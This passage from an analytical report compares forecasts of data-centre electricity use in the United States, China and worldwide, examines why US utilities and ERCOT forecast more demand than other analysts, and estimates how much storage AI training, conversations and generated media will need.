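Berkeley Lab's central figure for the United States and the industry figure for China add up to 1,423 TWh, over 40% more than the IEA expects for the whole world. Adding the IEA's own figures for all other countries would bring the total to 1,665 TWh, more than the IEA's highest case for 2035.

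The Chinese figure conflicts with the world total even if the American figure is ignored. If China used 774 of the world's 1,000 TWh, data centres in all other countries would use 226 TWh. They used about 368 TWh in 2025, so their consumption would have to fall by nearly 40% during a construction boom.

Berkeley Lab's figure is easier to fit within a global total of 1,000 TWh. If the United States used 649 TWh, the rest of the world would use the remaining 351 TWh, up from about 261 TWh in 2025. Growth of about a third in five years is possible but much slower than the agency expects.

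### Where the American gap comes from

The lab's 649 TWh is 223 TWh higher than the 426 TWh in the IEA's latest US projection. Part of the difference comes from cooling and other overhead. The lab's average PUE for 2030 is 1.36, and the IEA's is 1.23. With the IEA's PUE, the lab's total would be about 587 TWh, or 62 TWh lower.

The other 161 TWh of the gap comes from the computers and their overhead. The IEA's estimate of what US computers used in 2024 is slightly higher than Berkeley Lab's, so the starting point can't be the cause. Assumptions about how busy the servers are probably don't explain the gap either, because the IEA takes its utilisation rates and idle power from the lab's 2024 report and calculates a server's average power with a rearranged version of the lab's formula. The lab later lowered its assumption for inference utilisation, which reduced its forecast. Without that change,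 the gap would be wider.

The remaining factors are the number, size and location of the servers. Both organisations rely on IDC data. The agency lists a 2024 IDC forecast, which runs only to 2028, and checks it against other firms' data. In its Base Case, accelerator shipments in 2030 are 2.2 times those in 2025, in line with projections from the research firm Omdia. The lab uses later IDC data and extends them to 2030.

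They also assign chips to locations differently. The IEA divides global capacity among regions using sales data and project databases. The lab's US figure includes some custom chips that are in other countries. Excluding them would lower the US forecast but not the world total, because those chips still use electricity abroad.

Finally, the agency allows for delays in construction and grid connections, and the lab does not. It is impossible to say how many terawatt-hours this accounts for, because a memory shortage also reduces the shipment forecasts.

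If the lab is right about the United States and the agency's Base Case is right about every other country, the world total would be about 1,170 TWh. That seems a reasonable upper figure for planning, and it is higher than the total in any of the agency's current cases for 2030.

### The outlier for China

The industry figure for China in 2030, 774 TWh, is 2.8 times the IEA's. To reach it, consumption would have to grow by 46% a year from the IEA's 2025 estimate of 117 TWh. The IEA expects growth of about 19% a year, which is already slightly faster than worldwide data-centre consumption grew in 2025.

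A broader scope could explain part of the difference, because a total that included networks outside the data centres, such as mobile-phone towers, would be considerably higher than the agency's. A higher estimate of present use would also raise the total. In either case, the figure could not properly be added to Berkeley Lab's, which covers only data centres.

A world total of 1,665 TWh would also require an implausible amount of construction. The industry would need almost 400 GW of capacity at the agency's utilisation rate, so it would have to add about 280 GW in five years, or 56 GW a year, including cooling and ordinary servers. Memory production limits AI servers to about 25 GW a year until the end of 2027, so most of the growth would have to happen in the last three years of the decade. Senior Chinese officials have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and developers in China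 have cancelled many projects.

AI forecasts also depend on what they count. The IEA's 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres includes all the electricity used in those buildings. A forecast of 900 TWh for AI, the top of the range that Kamiya and Coroamă rejected, would require raising the world total to nearly 1,400 TWh or assuming that conventional data centres almost disappear.

### Energy per task and growth in use

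Multiplying the number of tasks by the energy each one needs gives an almost useless forecast of AI's electricity use, because both numbers are changing so quickly.

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Google reported a 33-fold reduction for its Gemini text prompts in the 12 months to May 2025. Better chips explain only a small part of these reductions, since the leading chips do 30–40% more work per unit of energy each year. The rest comes mostly from software and smaller models. Operators process many requests together, reuse earlier results, and store the model's numbers less precisely so that each calculation takes less work.

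At the same time, people are using AI for tasks that take much more energy. Generating a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and a video hundreds or thousands of times as much. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Agents call the model many times to complete a task, and can keep working when nobody is waiting for a reply.

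According to the IEA, a medium-sized open model uses about 0.05 watt-hours of GPU electricity to give a simple text answer. An agent that makes four to six calls to the same model, with reasoning switched on, uses about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much. The IEA gives the agent figure only as an order of magnitude because agents vary so widely. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the agent's task would use as little energy in three years as a simple text answer does today.

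Suppose people made 10 billion AI requests a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches. At 1 watt-hour each, a generous allowance for ordinary use, the requests would need:

10 billion × 365 × 1 watt-hour = 3.65 TWh a year.

This is less than 1% of what data centres used in 2025. If every request were an agent task using 50 watt-hours, the total would be about 180 TWh, more than all AI-focused data centres used that year. Even a perfect forecast of the number of requests would not predict electricity use to within a factor of 50.

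Projecting electricity use from efficiency gains alone is just as misleading. AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh in 2025. If they did the same amount of work and energy per task fell tenfold every year, they would need less than 0.01 TWh in 2030. The IEA instead projects that their consumption will triple. For that to happen with tenfold efficiency gains every year, the amount of work would have to grow 300,000-fold over the five years. If energy per task halved each year instead, the work would have to grow about 100-fold.

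Data centres can use more electricity even as AI becomes far more efficient. In 2025, electricity use by AI-focused sites grew by 50%. If each task needed only a tenth as much electricity as before, those sites did about 15 times as much work. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users, so work per user would have grown about fivefold. This calculation is rough because the same sites also train models and rank advertisements.

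Efficiency gains do not necessarily reduce total electricity use, partly because cheaper tasks attract more use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Better software also lets the same accelerator answer more requests, but the accelerator still draws plenty of power as long as there are enough requests to keep it busy. Total electricity use falls only if operators leave chips idle, switch them off or buy fewer of them.

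Efficient buildings reduce the total directly, but by much less. The IEA expects the global average PUE to fall from 1.38 to 1.29 between 2025 and 2030. Without that improvement, the Base Case would reach about 1,010 TWh instead of 945. In its High Efficiency Case, which adds better models and more processing on users' devices, the saving is 77 TWh, or 8%.

The agency starts from server shipments, so it doesn't have to guess how many videos people will generate in 2030. But those shipments depend on orders from AI companies, which have to make similar guesses about demand. Kauf infers future use from those orders, arguing that the level of investment implies rapid growth in new kinds of AI such as agents.

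That argument shows what the buyers expect, and they could be wrong. No company that publishes its energy per request has said how it will divide its planned capacity among text, video, agents and training. If demand for agents is lower than expected, companies will probably cut their orders, and the outcome would be closer to the Headwinds Case. If agents become common faster than expected, chip supply will limit their electricity use for the next few years.

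### A small share of the world, a large share of some places

World electricity consumption will grow from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to an agency forecast in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres using 1,000 TWh would account for 3.0% of the 2030 total, up from 1.7%. The Star mistakenly calls this 3% of global "energy". Data centres' share of all energy is much smaller, because the world also burns oil, gas and coal directly in vehicles, buildings and factories.

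Data centres' electricity demand is growing faster than that of most other users. It grew 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for all electricity demand, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But data centres start from a small share, so they account for slightly less than 10% of the world's growth in electricity demand to 2030. Industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning account for much of the rest.

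Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) reports that data centres account for about half of the growth in US electricity demand this decade. Berkeley Lab's central forecast is that they will use 11.8% of the country's electricity in 2030. If the agency's figure of 426 TWh is right and all other demand matches the lab's assumptions, their share would be about 8%. Both shares are several times the world average.

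Data centres are even more concentrated within countries. They already use 20–30% of the electricity in some states, regions and metropolitan areas, according to the IEA. In Alberta, Canada, developers requested 16 GW of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW. Portfolio lists Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas as places where prospective data-centre capacity far exceeds the peak load their grids can now carry.

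New construction will probably concentrate data centres further. About 60% of the world's capacity is in clusters, which the IEA defines as at least 500 MW of data centres within a radius of 100 km. The share would pass 65% once developers finish the sites under construction, and 70% if they also built everything they have announced. In Northern Virginia, nearly all planned projects are in or next to the existing cluster.

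## Why do utilities forecast more demand than other analysts?

US utilities' forecasts for data centres add up to more than most outside estimates. A utility starts with the customers who have asked it for a connection, and it plans for the hour of highest demand. Berkeley Lab and the IEA base their forecasts on the servers that manufacturers are likely to ship.

The best-known total comes from the consultancy Grid Strategies, whose report *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In 2022, these forecasts showed national peak demand growing by 24 GW over the next five years. The five-year figure rose to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Data centres account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW, but Wilson and colleagues think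 they are unlikely to add much more than 65 GW. If so, the utilities' figure for data centres is about 40% too high.

Utilities don't break down their growth consistently, so the 90 GW is partly a judgement. It also leaves out some real demand. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western states, no longer includes new data centres in its forecast because it expects them to arrange their own power.

Grid Strategies' November 2025 report is still the latest in its *Load Growth Forecast Reports*. NERC has since published a larger total of 224 GW, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*. NERC's total covers ten years, so it works out to about 22 GW of growth a year, compared with 33 GW a year in Grid Strategies' five-year total.

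### From a request to a forecast

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It forecasts ordinary demand with statistical models that relate past electricity use in each zone to the weather, the calendar, the economy and the equipment people own (POWER Magazine, *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory*). It then adjusts for rooftop solar, batteries and electric vehicles. These models can't predict a gigawatt data-centre campus in a place that has never had one, so local utilities report such projects and PJM adds them to its forecast separately.

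For each project, the forecaster has to estimate whether the developer will finish it, how much of the requested power it will draw, when it will open and how quickly it will fill with servers. Suppose a developer asks for 1,000 MW. The utility gives the project a 50% chance of completion, expects it to draw 70% of its request once full, and expects it to be half full in 2030:

1,000 MW × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 175 MW.

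If the utility had assumed an 80% chance of completion, 90% of the requested power and a full building by 2030, the same application would have added 720 MW. Georgia Power's model makes such deductions, including one for customers who may choose another utility. But Wilson and Meyer (2025) point out in *Forecasting for Large Loads* that the deductions often rest on professional judgement, because there is little historical data on facilities this large and new.

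### Requests that never become data centres

Developers have asked for 1,066 GW of grid connections for US data centres, equal to about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to serving only about 28% of the requested capacity, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. Much of the excess is double counting. A developer who doesn't know which utility can deliver power soonest may file the same project with several of them. Other applicants are speculators who have no customer or right to the land and hope to sell a site with a grid connection.

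Serious developers also have good reason to apply early. In Texas, they can now build large sites faster than planners can study and approve the power lines, according to the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT (2026)). A developer who waited for financing and a tenant before applying could end up with a finished building and no electricity. Developers therefore apply before anyone knows whether the project will go ahead.

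Many sites also request more power than they will draw, at least in their first years, which multiplies the effect of applying to several utilities. A data centre that will peak at 600 MW but asks three utilities for 1,000 MW each adds 3,000 MW to the country's connection queues, five times its real demand. Individual requests used to be around 50 MW and now often reach 1,000 MW or more, according to the finance chief of Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. At that size, a single duplicate can distort a whole region's forecast.

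Many projects drop out once developers have to commit money. AEP Ohio had more than 30 GW of prospective data-centre demand. After it required firmer financial commitments, about 13 GW went on to engineering studies and customers signed binding agreements for only 5.6 GW, according to EPSA's *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026). At Exelon, "high-probability" data-centre demand fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW within months of a similar requirement. This drop is more worrying for forecasters because Exelon had already judged all 18 GW likely.

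### Texas: 15.1% a year or 3.9%?

Texas accounts for 53 GW of the 166 GW, more than any other region. Wilson and colleagues report that ERCOT's filing had the state's annual electricity use rising from 486 TWh in 2025 to 984 TWh in 2030, or 15.2% a year. The energy-data firm Enverus gives almost the same rate, 15.1%, for ERCOT's published outlook, and itself expects 3.9%. Compounding both rates for five years from 486 TWh gives:

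- ERCOT: 486 × 1.151⁵ = 982 TWh
- Enverus: 486 × 1.039⁵ = 588 TWh

The difference of 393 TWh equals a constant demand of 45 GW for a year. Some data centres will generate their own electricity and need less from the grid, but Enverus finds that this explains only part of the gap.

There are good reasons to doubt the higher figure. ERCOT's increase of 498 TWh is more than the 457 TWh that Berkeley Lab expects all US data centres to add between 2024 and 2030. Factories, hydrogen plants and oil fields account for about 18 GW of the new Texas demand, but they would use only 158 TWh even if they ran non-stop.

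The filing's energy and peak figures are also hard to reconcile. An extra 498 TWh a year is an average of 57 GW, but the filing adds only 53 GW to the summer peak. New customers' average demand can't exceed their maximum, so the figures are compatible only if many of them switch off at the hour of peak demand, as cryptocurrency miners can.

Growth has been slow so far. Texas generated 1.6% more electricity in May 2026 than in May 2025, according to ERCOT. One month's weather can distort such a comparison, but if demand grew by 2% over the whole of 2026, it would then have to grow by almost 19% a year until 2030 to match the outlook, or by about 4.4% a year to match Enverus's forecast.

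ERCOT's forecasts of peak demand have since become even harder to interpret:

| Figure for Texas | Year it applies to | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Record as of late July 2026 | 2026 | 91 GW |
| Forecast in the 2025 FERC data | 2030 | 139 GW |
| 2025 forecast before ERCOT's discount | 2031 | 218 GW |
| 2025 forecast after the discount | 2031 | 150 GW |
| April 2026 base forecast | 2032 | 111 GW |
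| April 2026 forecast with reported projects | 2032 | 368 GW |
| Chief executive's figure, July 2026 | 2032 | about 175 GW |

ERCOT's base forecast covers economic growth, electric vehicles, rooftop solar and existing large users. Adding the medium and large projects that transmission companies reported raises it by 256 GW (Sinha, 2026, *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth*). State rules required ERCOT to publish the result, but ERCOT (2026) immediately said that it expected less growth and that the figure was "not a prediction of what will be built".

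The same forecast put peak demand in 2026 at about 112 GW, while ERCOT itself expected 90.5 to 98 GW, Utility Dive reported. The July record of 91.3 GW was near the bottom of ERCOT's range. The later figure of 175 GW comes from testimony to state senators, which Cobler (2026) reported in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*. It is 64 GW above the base forecast, so it would be right if the base forecast was correct and about a quarter of the reported demand materialised.

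### How grid operators discount requests

ERCOT's 2025 discount reduced the 2031 forecast by 31%, but a state commissioner sharply questioned the arithmetic, according to S&P Global. In May 2026, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) set out two new methods. One used a historical realisation rate, the share of computing sites due to start drawing power by March 2026 that had done so. The other used Batch Zero, a new review of large projects. ERCOT recommended the Batch Zero method, and the state regulator chose it.

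In Batch Zero, ERCOT examines large requests for power together instead of one at a time. Mature projects with completed studies become "Base Load" and receive all the power requested. Less advanced projects become "Studied Load", and ERCOT works out how much power the grid can reliably give them. It defers the rest to a later batch. The adjusted forecast is to use only the Base Load figure.

In June ERCOT expected at least 100 GW to qualify for one of the two groups. By September the provisional total was 192 GW, and the operator had excluded more than 300 GW, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott had meanwhile ordered an audit of data centres seeking connections. ERCOT paused the review and missed its August deadline for sorting the projects, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. This delayed the figure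 that the new forecast depends on. ERCOT planned to present the audit's results in December.

The rejected method had one clear advantage in that it measured how often projects actually materialise. A project can meet every Batch Zero condition and still open late or half empty. But the method's record was short, and projects due by early 2026 may be a poor guide to the much larger ones due in 2030.

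PJM applies a simpler rule. For the next three years, it counts a large project only if the customer has an electric service obligation or a construction commitment. Partly because of this stricter vetting, its January 2026 forecast put the 2028 summer peak 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, lower than the previous year's forecast had. Wilson and colleagues had reported in November that PJM was considering adjustments that could add up to 27 GW to its 2030 figure, but the new forecast was slightly lower than the previous one for every year through at least 2032.

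PJM is less strict about later years, for which developers don't yet need to show a commitment. It now expects the summer peak to grow by 3.6% a year over the next decade, up from 3.1% in its previous forecast. That would raise the peak from about 156 GW today to roughly 222 GW in ten years, with much of the growth coming in those later years.

### Are there enough chips?

Data centres can use all this power only if enough chips are made to fill them. If the utilities' total is higher than the power that the US share of the world's new accelerators could draw, some of their expected customers will not have the chips to use it.

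*LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (London Economics International, 2025) compares regional forecasts covering 77% of the US power market with optimistic projections of chip production. Those regions would need 90% of the chips projected to be made worldwide through 2030. If the rest of the country grew in proportion, the United States would need 117% of them. Yet the IEA expects the country to account for only about 45% of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2030.

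The Southern Environmental Law Center, which challenges the case for new gas plants in the region, commissioned the study, according to CIO Dive. The center had an interest in the answer, but the study's logic is sound. Any one utility may well win all the customers it expects, but the utilities can't all do so if their combined forecasts require more chips than the world will make.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits production to about 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to that memory, can limit production in the same way. With the IEA's figures for the US share and for cooling and other overhead, the American limit from memory would be:

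25 GW × 0.45 × 1.23 = about 14 GW a year, or 70 GW over five years.

The utilities' forecast of 90 GW would require adding 18 GW a year. This estimate excludes ordinary servers, which would raise the total, and the retirement of old machines, which would lower it. New memory factories should also lift the limit before 2030.

Newer chip-based forecasts are higher. The 65 GW benchmark that Wilson and colleagues cite comes from a mid-2024 projection by the investment bank TD Cowen. In July 2026 the research firm BNEF used a chip-based model to project US data-centre demand of about 118 GW by 2030 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). EPSA cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of 31 GW for 2025. If BNEF and Goldman Sachs measure demand in the same way, it would grow by 87 GW from 2025 to 2030, almost exactly what the utilities expect.

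Berkeley Lab's forecast is consistent with either 65 GW or 90 GW of extra peak demand, depending on how steadily data centres run. Large data centres in Dominion's Virginia territory had a load factor of 82% in 2024. At that rate, an extra 65 GW would add 467 TWh a year, close to the 457 TWh of growth in the lab's Reference Case. An extra 90 GW would add 646 TWh and take the national total to about 840 TWh, the top of the lab's range. At a load factor of 60%, however, 90 GW would add 473 TWh, which is also close to the growth in the Reference Case.

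The utilities' peak forecast for data centres may therefore be about right, but their energy forecasts are harder to defend. The new demand they forecast across all types of customer has a load factor of 96%, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that some utilities assume as much as 100% for large sites. Utilities that justify their 90 GW by saying that data centres often run well below their peak would have to lower their forecasts of how much electricity data centres will use.

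### The utilities' defence

A regulated utility generally has a duty to serve customers in its territory, and it can't wait until they arrive to start building. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) points out that planning and construction take so long that utilities need to begin now to meet the needs of 2040. If a forecast is too high, customers may pay for equipment they don't need. If it is too low, the utility may have to turn customers away or risk blackouts. PJM's latest capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available in future years, fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability target.

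Recent experience also gives utilities some reason to err on the high side. In 2022 they expected national peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but it grew by about 25 GW.

Contracts are better evidence than either argument. AEP, the parent company of AEP Ohio, had 190 GW of requests in its queue but cited customer commitments for only 24 GW of new demand by 2030, including 18 GW from data centres (S&P Global, 2025). A forecast based on those commitments already excludes about 87% of the queue. The Texas utility CenterPoint expects its load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029 and considers 14 GW of projects likely to qualify for the state's "Batch Zero" large-load interconnection (Walton, 2026).

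A contract reserves capacity but does not guarantee that the customer will use it. Utilities also have a financial reason to accept high forecasts. In their study of the Southeast, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues note that utilities are guaranteed to recover the cost of new power plants, while customers often bear the risk of overbuilding.

The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Experts say utilities' projected data center growth is speculative* (2026) cites such modelling, which gives the growth that utilities plan for in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas a roughly 0.2% chance of occurring. That figure is far too precise, because it depends on the ranges the modellers chose for chip supply, completion rates and other inputs, and a modest change to those ranges could move such a small probability several-fold. It is reasonable evidence only that the plans are near the top of the plausible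 range.

Exelon left its $41 billion investment plan unchanged after its expected data-centre demand fell by nearly 40%. The plan may never have depended on those data centres, though critics could conclude that utilities will build regardless of their forecasts.

### Making requests cost something

Deposits and other collateral discourage speculation because a developer loses money, or ties it up, by keeping a place in several queues. Dominion has proposed collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt in Virginia, or $1.5 billion for a 1 GW campus. That is a large sum for a land speculator but only 3–4% of the $40–50 billion cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre of that size, so a company that intends to build could probably afford it.

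Minimum bills discourage oversized requests. Indiana Michigan Power charges new large customers for at least 80% of the capacity in their contracts, which run for 12 years or more. A site that reserves 1,000 MW and peaks at 600 MW would pay for 800 MW. The rule still allows some padding, because the same site could reserve 750 MW and pay only for the 600 MW it uses. Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* cites modelling by the Brattle Group in which a large new customer could cut other customers' rates by about 6% or raise them by about 9%, depending partly on whether it arrived as promised.

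Under either measure, a utility still cannot see what a developer has filed with other utilities. A shared registry of each project's owner, location and size could show this and let forecasters count duplicates once. PJM has filed a proposal with FERC for a large-load registry. Duplicates would be hard to identify where a developer applies through several companies or proposes different sites for a single campus. Texas is checking projects by asking developers for leases or deeds and for permits, and ERCOT can remove a project from Batch Zero if its developer made materially false statements.

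Congress is also considering forecasting reform. On 15 September 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act, a bipartisan bill from Troy Balderson of Ohio that would still need to pass the Senate. EPSA, which represents independent power companies, says the bill would make forecasts more accurate and transparent. Those companies compete with utilities to build new plants, so they stand to gain if regulators become more sceptical of utilities' forecasts.

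## How much data storage will AI need?

Nobody knows how much of the world's storage AI uses. Drive makers know how many exabytes they sell to cloud companies, but not whether the buyers use them for training data, office backups or personal videos. Forecasts of AI's storage needs are therefore much less reliable than forecasts of its electricity use, and most come from companies that sell storage or from market-research firms. Simple arithmetic can help check them. The files needed to train even a very large model take up little space, but the output of AI systems could take up a great deal if people keep it.

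### Flash or disk?

A hard disk has to move an arm across a spinning platter to reach data, so it is slow at fetching scattered data. A flash drive (also called a solid-state drive, or SSD) has no moving parts and responds much faster, but it costs more. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) puts average prices in 2025 at about $66 per terabyte for flash, $15 for disk and $2 for magnetic tape. Lauhoff and Shahidi both work in IBM's tape business, and their tape price excludes the machine that reads the cartridges.

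AI companies store several kinds of data:

- Training data is the text, images and video that a model learns from. The full collection can sit on disk, and software can copy the next portion to flash before the accelerators need it.
- Checkpoints are saved copies of a half-trained model. Accelerators may have to wait for a save to finish, so new checkpoints need fast storage and old ones can move to disk.
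- Logs record a running service's prompts, answers and errors. Staff seldom reread them, so disk is fast enough.
- Saved context spares a model from reprocessing a long conversation whenever the user adds a line. It needs memory or flash while the conversation is active and can move to disk during a long pause.
- Generated text, images and video need quick access at first. Whatever people keep can mostly go on disk.

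Most business data does not need to be retrieved quickly. Monroe (2023), in *Preservation or Deletion*, assumed that only 8% of new business storage holds data in constant use, while 57–61% holds data that nobody opens for days, weeks or years. These are a consultant's assumptions rather than measurements, but they help explain why cloud companies still buy so many disks.

### The size of a training run

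The leading AI companies rarely say how much they store, so any estimate needs some assumptions. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. It saves a thousand checkpoints along the way:

- Training text: 20 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 80 TB
- One checkpoint: 1 trillion parameters × 16 bytes = 16 TB
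- All checkpoints: 1,000 × 16 TB = 16,000 TB, or 16 petabytes (PB)

Sixteen bytes per parameter is enough to store the parameters and the extra numbers the training software needs to resume where it stopped. The finished model takes up only 2 TB, at 2 bytes per parameter.

The training text would fit on two 44 TB drives, the largest size mentioned in Seagate's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The checkpoints, at 16 PB, would need 364 of these drives. At the average disk price for 2025, that much storage costs about $240,000, whereas a gigawatt of cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40–50 billion.

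Storage speed matters more than capacity here. One disk writing 0.25 gigabytes a second would take almost 18 hours to save a 16 TB checkpoint, and thousands of accelerators might stand idle during that time. A thousand such disks writing in parallel would take about a minute, and a thousand flash drives writing 5 gigabytes a second each would take about three seconds. Reading the training text requires much less speed. Reading 80 TB over a two-month run takes about 15 megabytes a second, which a single disk could supply if it read the text in order.

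Training on text can't be a major cause of the growth in storage demand. Manufacturers shipped about 1,645 EB of hard disks in 2025, according to Lauhoff and Shahidi, and the 16 PB of checkpoints is 0.001% of that. A thousand training runs of this size worldwide in a year would need 16 EB, or 1% of the year's disks, if every checkpoint were kept. Companies collect far more text than they use, but a hundred times as much would be only 8 PB.

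Video takes up much more space. Seagate expects robots and self-driving cars to need models trained on millions of hours of video. At 5 megabits a second, a common rate for compressed high-definition video, an hour takes up 2.25 GB and 100 million hours 225 PB. A hundred companies with separate collections of that size would need 22.5 EB. Raw recordings from a car's cameras and other sensors are much larger than compressed video, so a company that kept all of them could need many times more.

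### Conversations, context and generated video

Text needs little storage even when people use AI constantly. If people made 10 billion requests a day and each involved 100,000 tokens, as a long agent task might, a year of text would come to about 1.5 EB.

Saved context is far larger. As a language model reads a conversation, it calculates a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them again as it writes. Engineers call the stored numbers the KV cache. Take an invented model with 80 layers, each of which keeps 8 groups of 128 keys and 128 values at 2 bytes apiece:

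80 × 8 × (128 + 128) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token.

A conversation of 100,000 tokens then has a cache of 33 GB, although its text takes up only 0.4 MB. Cache size varies widely between models, and some designs make it much smaller. Reloading 33 GB takes about two minutes from a single hard disk and about seven seconds from a fast flash drive, so an operator who keeps caches on hard disks has to spread each one over many disks.

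The following estimates use deliberately generous assumptions:

| Data | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text and checkpoints for training | 1,000 very large training runs | 16 EB |
| Video for training | 100 companies with 100 million hours each | 22.5 EB |
| Text of conversations | 10 billion requests a day, kept for a year | 1.5 EB |
| Generated images | 1 billion a day at 2 MB, kept for a year | 0.7 EB |
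| Generated video clips | 100 million a day at 20 MB, kept for a year | 0.7 EB |
| Saved context | 1 billion long conversations a day, kept for one day | 33 EB |
| Total | | about 74 EB |

The total is 4.5% of the disk capacity shipped in 2025. If companies stored three copies of everything for safety, it would be 13.5%.

The result depends mostly on how long operators keep the context cache. If they kept it for a year instead of a day, the last item alone would grow from 33 EB to 12 ZB, about seven times the capacity of all the disks shipped in 2025. They have little reason to do that, because a model can rebuild the cache from 0.4 MB of text. Keeping the cache saves accelerator time, so it is worthwhile when the user is likely to return soon.

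Seagate and SK hynix, which makes memory chips and flash, argue in a joint white paper that operators should spread the cache over memory, flash and disk to keep more of it. Both companies would gain if operators took this advice. IDC describes much of the data generative AI produces as "ephemeral, cached, or selectively retained", so counting everything AI creates would overstate the number of drives needed.

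### Why the storage forecasts differ

Two firms have published very different figures for what each calls data-centre storage capacity. Gartner's figure for 2024 is just over 1 ZB, while the property firm JLL puts 2023 at 10.1 ZB. Other forecasts for the end of the decade run from a few zettabytes to more than 70:

| Forecast | What it covers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, November 2024 | Disk and flash in data centres | Probably one year's shipments | 2.49 ZB in 2028 |
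| Ogus, 2022 | Cloud storage | New capacity per year | Over 7 ZB in 2030 |
| Monroe, March 2023 | Business disk, flash and tape | One year's shipments | 11.4 ZB in 2030 |
| Monroe, March 2023 | Business disk, flash and tape | Installed base | 35.8 ZB in 2030 (26.5–73.1) |
| IDC, July 2023, via JLL | All storage, including personal devices | Installed base | 21.0 ZB in 2027 |
| National Academies, 2024 | All storage worldwide | Installed base | 26.3 ZB in 2030 |

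JLL's forecast for data-centre storage actually covers storage everywhere, including phones and laptops. Steele (2024) wrote in JLL's press release, *Growth of AI creates unprecedented demand for global data centers*, that data-centre storage would grow from 10.1 ZB in 2023 to 21.0 ZB in 2027, but a footnote gives the source as IDC's StorageSphere, which counts storage of all kinds. The trade site Facilities Dive correctly described the same numbers as covering data centres and "endpoint devices".

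The growth rate in the press release, 18.5% a year over five years, also doesn't fit those two figures, which imply 20% a year over four. It does fit a series that starts at about 9.0 ZB in 2022, which would be a plausible next value after IDC's 7.9 ZB for 2021. JLL therefore seems to have copied the IDC series accurately but described it as something narrower. JLL's figures are not independent evidence about data centres, and they aren't specific to AI.

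The Gartner forecast by Kim and colleagues, which rises from 1 ZB in 2024 to 2.49 ZB in 2028, almost certainly refers to annual shipments, since data centres must already have held well over 1 ZB by 2024. This is growth of about 26% a year. Shipments from 2024 to 2028 would add up to an installed base of about 8.3 ZB. At the same growth rate, annual shipments would reach 3.9 ZB in 2030.

In *The Looming Need for Molecular Storage*, Ogus (2022) expected "over 7 ZB per year by 2030", with data growing about 40% a year. Ogus is an engineer at Microsoft's cloud business, a large buyer of drives. At that growth rate, 7 ZB in 2030 implies 0.66 ZB in 2023, close to the roughly 0.6 ZB of nearline drives shipped that year, so Ogus was probably forecasting new cloud drives rather than the total in use. The presentation argued for storing data in molecules such as DNA, which would be more useful if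 demand outgrew ordinary drives.

Monroe's 35.8 ZB is the total in use, assuming companies replace equipment every five years. The range around it depends only on how fast shipments grow from 2022. Growth of 25% a year gives 26.5 ZB in 2030, and growth of 45%, which Monroe called "perhaps (un)likely", gives 73.1 ZB. Fujifilm, IBM and Twist Bioscience, which sell tape, tape systems and synthetic DNA, sponsored the paper, which argues that too much rarely used data sits on disks. The paper also counts tape at 2.5 times its physical capacity to allow for data compression.

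If IDC's series kept growing at 18.5% a year after 2027, it would reach about 35 ZB in 2030. That is nearly the same as Monroe's figure, but only by coincidence, since IDC includes personal devices and Monroe does not. The National Academies' *Future Data Storage Technologies* (2024) uses growth trends from Trendfocus and projects only 26.3 ZB for all storage worldwide in 2030. IDC has become more cautious. In its *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025), research manager Adam Wright described the growth of storage capacity as "defined by uncertainty and restraint", even though the world was creating data ever faster.

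Recent shipments are a better starting point than any of these totals. Seagate expects its nearline shipments to grow by around 25% a year over the next few years. If all disk shipments grew at that rate from 1,645 EB in 2025, they would reach 5.0 ZB in 2030, and the disks shipped from 2026 to 2030 would hold 16.9 ZB. Shipments would have to grow by about 34% a year to reach Ogus's 7 ZB. Monroe's forecasts of disk shipments for the same five years add up to 25 ZB, which looks too high because his forecast for 2025 was already a third above actual shipments of disks of every kind.

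The analyst Tom Coughlin's forecast is close to Ogus's. The storage dealer Horizon Technology reports Coughlin's forecast for disk capacity in 2030 as "over 6.5EB", but the unit must be zettabytes, because Seagate alone ships about 220 EB in three months. A reasonable range for planning is that data centres will add 4 to 7 ZB of storage in 2030 for all their data, not only data for AI.

### Drive makers can't meet demand

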